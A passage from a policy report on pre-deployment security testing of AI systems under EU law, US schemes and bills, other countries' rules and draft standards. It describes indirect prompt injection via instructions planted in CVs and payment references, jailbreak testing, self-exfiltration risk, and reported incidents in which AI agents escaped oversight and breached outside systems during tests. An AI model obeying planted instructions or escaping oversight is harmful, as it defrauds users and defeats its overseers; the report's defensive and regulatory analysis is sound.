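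Others also use the Act's terms broadly. Punzi and colleagues include "white-fonting", the hiding of text in CVs, in their checklist for Article 15(5). *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which maps the Act's requirements to risks, translates the disputed phrase as "adversarial input". According to The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) goes further and uses "evasion attacks" for malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* lists prompt injection among the methods the BSI's guide covers. The BSI was advising people who run language models, not interpreting the AI Act, but its usage makes it harder to argue that "model evasion" has only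 the narrow meaning.

Indirect prompt injection almost certainly falls under the Act, whatever the list of attacks includes. The strongest argument is that the first sentence of Article 15(5) covers unauthorised third parties who alter a system's output by exploiting a vulnerability, as an applicant does by planting an instruction in a CV.

Direct injection is less certain to be covered. A recruiter with a valid login who prompts the screening system to reveal confidential data is an authorised user, and perhaps not a third party. EN 304 223, by contrast, covers end-users better than outsiders.

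The list of attacks in Article 15 does not name prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a system's input, so a provider that uses the list as a checklist could overlook it. The same could happen with EN 304 223. The draft standard prEN 18282 does define prompt injection, so the omission would matter less if the Commission cited that standard. No authority can enforce Article 15 against a provider before December 2027, so whether it covers prompt injection may remain unsettled for some time.

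### Conformity assessment as a condition of sale

Article 16 requires the provider to put the system through a conformity assessment before placing it on the market or putting it into service. In this assessment, the provider or an outside body establishes that the system meets the requirements, including those in Articles 9 and 15. The provider must also affix the CE marking and sign an EU declaration of conformity, which it has no proper basis for signing without the required tests. The same rules apply to a bank that builds a CV screener for its own use.

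For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. The European Union's amending regulation notes that only biometric systems, of the Annex III uses, can currently need an outside assessor. The CV screener's provider therefore sets the thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and signs the declaration. This makes later supervision important, and authorities can require the provider to demonstrate conformity. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* puts the maximum fine for breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

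AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment required by the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it applies harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer can use that option for a high-risk AI system only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. No manufacturer can meet that condition while the cybersecurity standard is still a draft and no common specification replaces it.

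A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider whose product depends on another company's model should therefore decide early how to handle new versions of that model, since any that go beyond the changes it described in advance could require a new assessment.

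### When the duties start

The postponement gives providers 16 more months for the uses in Annex III and a year more for AI in regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 and 15 and the duty to undergo conformity assessment, for Annex III uses such as recruitment |
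| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the standards, common specifications and guidance meant to explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise compliance. It concluded that keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 would have added costs it could not justify. This reasoning is plausible for Article 15, since a company told to be "resilient" with no agreed way to measure resilience could spend heavily on the wrong tests. But the new dates are fixed and will apply even if the cybersecurity standard is late again.

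The amendments removed machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already protects people at least as well.

The new rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The amending regulation applies this exemption to a whole type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same design. A firm that sells its first CV screener in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting Article 15. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.

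The exemption for older systems suits a lift controller better than a language model, because attacks on language models change quickly and a design that nobody updates is likely to become less secure. Yet replacing the model with a safer one may count as a significant change, in which case the provider loses the exemption. The regulation does not specify how to treat a change made purely for security, so providers of older systems have some reason to delay improvements.

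### The Cyber Resilience Act

Many high-risk AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security rules for "products with digital elements", including software sold on its own. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's new date for Annex III.

Under a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act is treated as complying with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the three conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet that Act's rules on handling vulnerabilities, and the EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

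Under the third condition, the manufacturer must still show the level of protection that Article 15 demands, so it cannot rely on encrypted connections and prompt updates alone if it has done nothing about planted instructions. The rule itself was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the European Union repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible. It covers only cybersecurity, so the manufacturer must still satisfy Article 9 and the requirements on accuracy and robustness. Nolte and colleagues mention that, under Article 42(2), a manufacturer can also rely on a certificate issued under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, to the extent that the certificate covers the requirements in Article 15.

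The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security and to include reports of the tests that verify conformity in their technical documentation. It does not specify how many attacks to test or set a pass mark. It gives manufacturers little more guidance on how to test for prompt injection than EN 304 223 does.

An essential requirement of the Cyber Resilience Act is that products, where applicable, reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This could cause trouble for products built on language models. If David C is right that LLMs are inherently confusable, every such product has a known weakness, and on a strict reading none could be sold. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this. Because the requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, a manufacturer could argue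 that a vulnerability is not practically exploitable if, for instance, the system cannot pay a new payee without the customer's confirmation. Manufacturers would be wise to support that argument with testing.

### Banks and the payment assistant

Article 15 does not cover the payment assistant, but the bank still has a legal duty to test it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial companies since January 2025, requires all but the smallest to test, at least once a year, every computer system that supports a critical or important function. An assistant that can move customers' money very probably supports such a function.

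DORA lists suitable kinds of test, including vulnerability assessments and penetration tests, and requires independent testers, who may be the bank's own staff. It has no separate rules for AI and does not mention prompt injection. A bank could therefore test the assistant's servers and login thoroughly but not the payment reference field, though it would be hard to defend that choice after an attack. If the software firm sells the assistant as a product, the firm also has duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

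### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act's other testing duty applies to companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models, on which other firms build assistants and screeners. The Act treats a model as posing systemic risk when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious, large-scale harm. It presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

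Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The evaluation includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

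This adversarial testing is partly security testing and partly capability evaluation. A tester who jailbreaks a model to see whether it will help with a biological weapon learns how well the model's safeguards resist attack and what the model can do once they fail. The duty covers only systemic risks, however. A weakness that let attackers take over thousands of companies' agents at once might be a systemic risk, but a planted instruction that moves one applicant up a bank's shortlist is not. A model provider can therefore meet Article 55 without producing the test results that the maker of a CV screener needs.

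A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets out how providers can meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to assess at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- offensive hacking
- harmful manipulation

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider must establish the full extent of what the model can do, including when it has tools and works as part of a larger system. It then combines these evaluations with risk scenarios, estimates of harm and evidence from use, and decides whether the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it is not, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Outside evaluators also take part in this process. The Code expects safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, so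 the provider cannot test them only with ordinary requests.

The Code's security measures are closer to ordinary computer security. They include access controls, encryption, protection against dishonest insiders, independent security testing and simulated attacks. They also address self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the provider's control. For models that companies release only as a service, these are the most demanding security tests in EU AI law, but they mostly protect the model from theft and do little to stop an outsider from giving it instructions through a document.

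Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Code's approach to misuse broadly appropriate but doubt that it works as well for agents. Filters and refusals work best against single harmful requests. They can miss harm that builds up over a long series of harmless-looking actions, and so can periodic outside evaluations.

Signing the Code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Under the European Union's July regulation, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", although Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the Code does. To demonstrate compliance, providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, or they can choose other means.

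### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can use its own evaluation to check what the provider reports about adversarial testing. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

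The July amendments also strengthened the AI Office's role in supervising AI systems, as opposed to models. It now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises in the EU, order companies to give access to their systems and explain them, and appoint independent experts. A company that refuses to cooperate risks periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. If a high-risk system under the AI Office's sole responsibility needs an outside assessment before sale, the Office is also responsible for that assessment, though notified bodies will carry it out.

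If a model developer sells its own CV screener, the AI Office supervises both the model and the screener. If the software firm builds a screener on the same model, a national authority supervises the screener and the AI Office supervises only the model. This split is awkward for prompt injection, because the weakness is in the model but the harm depends on what the screener is allowed to do. The national authority might find that planted instructions work too often, but only the AI Office could act against the model's supplier.

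The AI Office will need skilled staff to use these powers. Under the amended Act, it is to receive "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money depends on later budgets.

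## Testing duties and voluntary schemes outside the EU

The United States has no federal counterpart to the testing duties in the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a bill the campaign group proposed on 4 December 2026, no federal law requires anyone to evaluate an AI system's risks before release. Federal agencies test models that developers submit voluntarily, and three states require developers to publish how they manage risk. Congress has not passed bills that would go further.

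Most of these schemes are about evaluating capabilities, and only a few touch on whether an attacker could take control of a model. The software firm that sells the bank its payment assistant would find almost nothing in them about instructions planted in a payment reference.

### Voluntary federal testing before release

The US government began testing unreleased models under President Biden. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has voluntary agreements with major developers. Under these agreements, it evaluates models before release for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

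Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* describes a second process, which President Trump added by executive order on 2 June 2026. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way to benchmark models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials.

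Under a White House executive order, a developer can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The developer and the government can pick these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance, according to Mondaq's *White House issues executive order targeting frontier AI models*.

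Lawyers have wondered how long this will remain voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes the "significant institutional architecture" it creates, including the classified benchmarks and the review window before release. The firm also calls it the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before deployment, which seems slightly overstated given CAISI's agreements. But its point about architecture is a good one, because a later government that wanted compulsory testing would already have a threshold, a timetable and agencies with experience of testing.

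Officials finished the framework by its August deadline, a White House official told reporters. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of whether a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks. The bank could not use such tests to find out whether a model obeys planted instructions, and it probably could not see the results anyway because the benchmarking is classified.

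### The restriction on two Anthropic models

One compulsory federal decision in 2026 depended on how well a model's safeguards held up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the US government used its export-control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply. The company understood the trigger to be a finding about the models' safeguards.

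The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, about three weeks after imposing it. CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards in the meantime and judged them "extraordinarily strong". The government set conditions on detecting security risks, working together on standards and reporting malicious activity.

Testing whether people can get past a model's safeguards is security testing, even though the government was presumably worried about what the model would help them do afterwards. So a federal body has shown that it can do this kind of test quickly when a product's availability depends on it, though it did so after release and for one company.

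Riegler and colleagues point out that there was also no shared standard for scoring how serious the original finding was, so governments and companies improvised under time pressure. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with some of its partners, but it is unclear whether other developers or any government will adopt it. Until somebody does, a developer can't know in advance what result would lead to a suspension. The provider of a CV screener under the AI Act is better off in this respect, because Article 9 at least makes it fix its thresholds before testing.

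### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump released a one-page accord that he had signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, X and Nvidia. He called it "morally binding". Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, lists four layers of controls that it asks of companies:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
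- an internal team that checks whether those controls, and the company's monitoring and detection, work as intended
- an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the auditors and from the teams running the controls

In Singh's account, the external auditor assesses the company's control and monitoring systems, and so could approve its monitoring without ever attacking one of its models. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the job in less detail, saying that auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which is easy to misread as a test of the product.

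The internal controls are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which casts the model as a possible attacker. Such controls help a little with prompt injection, since good monitoring might catch an agent that an outsider had hijacked to attack another company's systems. They would help less in the case of the bank, whose hijacked assistant makes an ordinary payment through a system it has permission to use.

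The accord does not tie any of these steps to a release date, and its reported terms include no penalty for companies that ignore them. But the signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and promised to meet regularly to establish standards. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members.

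### What California, New York and Illinois require

The state laws are binding, but they mostly require developers to disclose information. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can choose how to assess catastrophic risk, and they can comply without using outside evaluators as long as they disclose that they used none.

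In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid both risks by producing evidence. It lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. The report also accepts that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Without capable evaluators, the state would mostly have to rely on what companies chose to report.

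New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models.

On resistance to attack, SB 53 is closest to the European Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A developer's framework must cover how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering. The law has no provision aimed at instructions planted in a document. A firm that only builds a payment assistant on someone else's model is also very unlikely to count as a large frontier developer.

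Campaigners want states to go further for products that children use. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a template for state legislatures, would require independent safety testing of chatbots before deployment if minors will foreseeably use them. The state's attorney general could enforce it, and private citizens could sue. Unlike the frontier laws, it would apply according to who uses a product, not how capable the model is, so it could cover small companies. But it concerns harm to children, so a tester might cover only the attacks that a child could use to get round the safeguards.

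### Bills before Congress

Several members of Congress have proposed compulsory testing or audits since 2025. The most direct of the 2026 bills is Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, which would require government testing of the most advanced models (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*).

PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to register each frontier model and give the NSA its weights and runtime details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The bill would also create a test-bed at the NSA, incident databases and a board on AI risk within NIST.

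The bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. The government would presumably test for those dangers. The new vulnerability processes might also cover attacks on the models themselves, but it is unclear from the bill's summary whether they would. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026) records that the Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee after Warner introduced it on 21 July.

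In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan prefer private auditors. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would make large frontier developers hire an "Independent Verification Organization" licensed through CAISI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these organisations would carry out verification twice a year. Developers would have to explain how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the draft defines as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to describe how they secure model weights. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

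A fixed schedule of two checks a year is poorly suited to companies that release several models a year, because a model could be on sale for months before a verifier examined it. But the schedule also covers models that a company uses internally and never releases, and the draft expressly includes risks from internal use.

In late July, the two representatives turned part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation". It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

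An older Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closest to security testing in its wording. The bill, which Senator Josh Hawley backs, would set up an evaluation programme under the Energy Secretary. According to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, the programme would red-team models "to search for vulnerabilities" and help third parties carry out evaluations. But "vulnerabilities" could mean weaknesses that an attacker exploits or just dangerous behaviour.

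US Senate leaders tried to negotiate a bill in September. The negotiators had published no text, but Stan (2026) relays the reported terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts. Under one option reported by Reuters in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps.

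By 29 September those talks had stalled. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October the committee's top Democrat published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

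The table compares the main American schemes and proposals.

| Scheme | Who tests | What they test | When | Binding? | Resistance to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Before release | No | Not the stated focus, but CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards in June |
| June order and August framework | Federal agencies | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | No |
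| September accord | Companies and external auditors | Whether internal controls work | During training and deployment | No | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | Companies, by methods they choose | Catastrophic risks | Report due when a model is deployed | Yes | Protection of model weights |
| Warner's S. 5061 | Federal government | Dangers to security, the economy and the public | NSA access at least 21 days before release | Not passed | Unclear |
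| House discussion draft | Licensed private verifiers | Developers' handling of catastrophic risks | Twice a year | Not passed | Protection of model weights |
| *AI Threat Prevention Act* | Independent testers | Safety of dangerous systems | Before use or deployment | Proposal only | Unclear |

### NIST's guidance on attacks

NIST, CAISI's parent body, has published advice on the question that most of these schemes leave out. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from July 2024, supplements a general framework for writing secure software. It advises developers to include AI models in their ordinary code testing, and lists methods including penetration testing, red teaming and adversarial testing. In August 2025 NIST also proposed "control overlays", which would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI,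 such as generative AI and AI agents. NIST's experiment on hijacking agents belongs with the methods in "Measuring resistance to prompt injection".

Like ETSI's EN 304 223, the guidance is voluntary for private companies, and the July 2024 document lets the developer decide what result is good enough. The bank could still write the guidance into a contract with its software firm, and would then get more testing of planted instructions than from any scheme in the table.

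### China, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

China has the firmest duty to test before release and, unusually, sets a numerical pass mark. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document of February 2024, explains how to carry out the assessment. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

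"Security" here means mainly that the service does not produce content the government forbids. The test would reveal little about whether an assistant obeys instructions hidden in third-party data. Still, it shows that a regulator can write an acceptance criterion for a language model if it is willing to set a numerical threshold. Writing such a criterion is easier for a fixed bank of questions than for attackers who change their approach after each failure.

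South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models, trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, but it does not prescribe adversarial testing. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency deals with attacks more directly in its voluntary guidelines of October 2024 on securing AI systems, which advise organisations to release a system only after appropriate security checks and evaluation.

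In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable". Because the AI system was the intruder, that kind of incident would probably shape any resulting law. Lawmakers would have to decide separately whether to require tests of whether outsiders can hijack an AI system.

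### Should independent testing be compulsory?

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders to ask for enforceable government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits of AI models. They also asked Congress to let states add stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

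Their main evidence was the summer's incidents in which AI agents escaped oversight and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' systems. They argued that companies had not been fully open about such incidents and that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The point about voluntary commitments is hard to dispute for the June framework, which developers can decline to join. A lawmaker could reply that the major developers take part in CAISI's tests, so a mandate would change little for them. It would matter most for a company that refused to take part, or that withdrew when a test put a launch at risk.

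The Future of Life Institute, which also signed the letter, went further in December. It proposed banning the most dangerous systems and requiring independent testing before others are "used or deployed". Testing before use matters because some of the summer's incidents involved models that companies had not released. A test required only before release could have come too late.

The federal government argues that burdensome rules hold back American innovation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the rules that Trump has removed, along with a December 2025 order against "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime resulting from varying State laws". The complaint about state laws is reasonable, because a developer facing different tests in many states would spend a lot on repeated work. But it supports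 having one national test at least as much as having no test. The coalition worries that Congress would use a weak national test to override stronger state laws.

J.B. Branch of Public Citizen complained in Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation* that the House draft would override state action in favour of federal testing frameworks "that do not yet exist".

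Critics can argue that compulsory testing is premature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed US federal framework, objects that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on evaluation methods and deliverables that nobody has developed yet. If Congress mandated them now, companies would have to meet undefined requirements. The American Enterprise Institute likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

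The missing test methods are a serious problem, and the EU postponed its own high-risk rules partly because standards were late. But the gaps don't justify waiting for a complete set of methods. Congress could follow Article 9 of the AI Act and require developers to set their metrics and thresholds before a test, then document the result. Some would choose lax thresholds, as some European providers probably will, but regulators could at least compare them. Disclosure under SB 53 can also help with this if the state has people who can check what companies publish.

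The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, emphasises ordinary computer security. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), it blames the summer's breaches on companies that failed to take basic precautions when testing frontier systems connected to the internet. The victims included the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face and the Australian healthcare system's website. The companies also monitored the tests so poorly that they did not notice most of the incidents until long afterwards. According to the EFF, they could have prevented the breaches with long-established security practices.

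The breaches happened during tests, so a law that forced developers to run more tests, on more capable models and against a deadline, could cause further breaches unless it also required them to isolate and monitor the test systems. But supporters of binding rules can answer that these precautions were already well known and voluntary, and that some of the richest companies in the world did not take them.

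## How a pre-deployment security test is carried out

EN 304 223, the AI Act and most American schemes leave organisations to work out how to test an AI system. The draft European standard prEN 18282 offers more help. It sets out the steps in order, from describing the system to documenting the results, and one clause is devoted to testing. Guides from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and from the government of Singapore supply much of the practical detail.

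### The draft standard's status

prEN 18282, still unpublished, went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, and the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. Given the earlier delay, that date could slip too.

The standards bodies sell the full draft but have made its contents list, introduction and definitions public. These parts show which subjects the clauses cover, but readers need the full text to see how strict the requirements are.

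It is intended for high-risk systems under the AI Act but can also apply to other systems, so the bank could use it for its payment assistant. It covers only weaknesses specific to AI, so the bank would still have to test the assistant's servers and login under ordinary security standards.

### From assets to protective measures

Judging by the headings, the work starts with the system's purpose, where it runs and which assets need protection. An annex covers assets specific to AI, and CEN-CENELEC marks it as normative, so it is part of the requirements.

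The next clauses cover vulnerabilities, then threats, then risks. In the bank's case, the vulnerability is that the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and the threat is a stranger who plants instructions in a payment reference. The draft defines risk as a combination of how probable an incident is and how much loss or disruption it would cause. Security teams often begin with threats, but the draft's order suits a language model because the bank knows the model's main weakness before it has considered any attackers.

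The clause on risks has a heading on risk acceptance, which comes before the clauses on measures and testing. This order suggests that a provider should decide, at least partly, which risks it can tolerate before it sees any test results.

The clause on measures covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. For each, it separately lists prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. At the bank, labels that mark payment references as data would help prevent an injection, and alerts on failed transfers would help detect one. Staff could respond by switching the assistant off, and resolve the problem by changing its design. A program that blocks transfers to payees the customer has not confirmed is a control, because it limits the damage after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

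The draft has a separate heading for threats to generative AI, including language models, but judging by the page numbers, that section is about a page long at most. Where a protective technique is not mature enough for a system, the draft lets the provider use an alternative measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible for prompt injection, which no technique fully prevents, but a provider could also interpret the rule loosely to avoid an expensive measure.

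### What the testing clause covers

Clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements", takes up less than four pages. The table reads its main headings together with the draft's definitions.

| Heading in clause 11 | What it probably deals with |
|---|---|
| Life cycle triggers | Events that call for a test, such as a release or a new model |
| Poisoning resistance testing | Whether corrupted data changes the system's behaviour |
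| Adversarial testing | Choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and assuming what the attacker knows |
| Confidentiality testing | Whether an attacker can extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions |
| Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Whether an attacker can exploit flaws in the model |
| Composite and red-team testing | Whether an attacker can succeed by combining several weaknesses |
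| Acceptance criteria | What result counts as a pass |

Prompt injection is not among these headings, although the draft defines both forms of it. It most likely belongs under adversarial testing, but the draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while running, so an instruction hidden in one of the bank's own help pages could count as poisoning, indirect prompt injection or both. The bank should list this attack by name in its test plan, or each team may assume another has covered it.

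The draft also defines "model flaws", a term the AI Act leaves unexplained, as weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation. Configuration includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Careless instructions from the bank's developers to the assistant could count as a model flaw.

CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure is adequate. But the part on acceptance criteria shares one page with four other headings, so it can hardly contain numerical thresholds for every kind of system. Providers will probably still have to set their own thresholds, as Article 9 of the AI Act already requires.

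A test result also means little without an assumption about what the attacker knows. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* explains how to choose one for evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model produce an error. If attackers could get hold of the model's parameters, the testers use them too. If not, the testers work from the model's outputs alone, or build a substitute model, find inputs that cause errors in it, and try those inputs on the real model. They stop once they have put in as much effort as the attacker plausibly would.

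The guide gives the example of a private model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The testers find no harmful error by working from the model's outputs. However, an expert could train a copy of the model in a few days using an existing database of horse photographs with ages. The testers train such a copy and use it to find an image that also fools the real model and would cause unacceptable harm. The system therefore fails the test, though it would have passed if the testers had assumed a less patient attacker.

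Prompt injection testers should assume that attackers know the published attacks. Someone attacking a bank's assistant won't have the model's parameters but can open an account and practise on the assistant. A realistic test therefore gives testers many attempts and lets them learn from each failure.

### What the published guides test and record

A second OWASP guide, the *OWASP AI Testing Guide*, has chapters on testing the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. Its contents list includes separate tests for prompt injection and indirect prompt injection. Version 1.0 came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

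The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers five risks, including leaks of sensitive data and adversarial prompts. It organises testing into three steps: identifying the risks and setting thresholds, running the tests, and assessing the results.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* is a draft from August 2026, open for comment until 6 October. It helps an organisation design its own assessment in four stages, starting from its objectives. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights thinks NIST chose this starting point because organisations can become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

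An earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), concerns tests that run a language model through a fixed set of tasks.

| Guide | What testers examine | What they record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Model, tools, retrieved data, infrastructure and messages between agents | Steps to reproduce each finding, how often it occurs, its severity, and areas left untested | Voluntary guide |
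| IMDA | Whole application first, then parts such as filters and the system prompt | Thresholds and any changes to them, results by attack technique, variation between runs | Voluntary, version 1.0 |
| NIST, AI 200-2 | Whatever the organisation's objectives call for | Data on the qualities it chose to measure | Draft |
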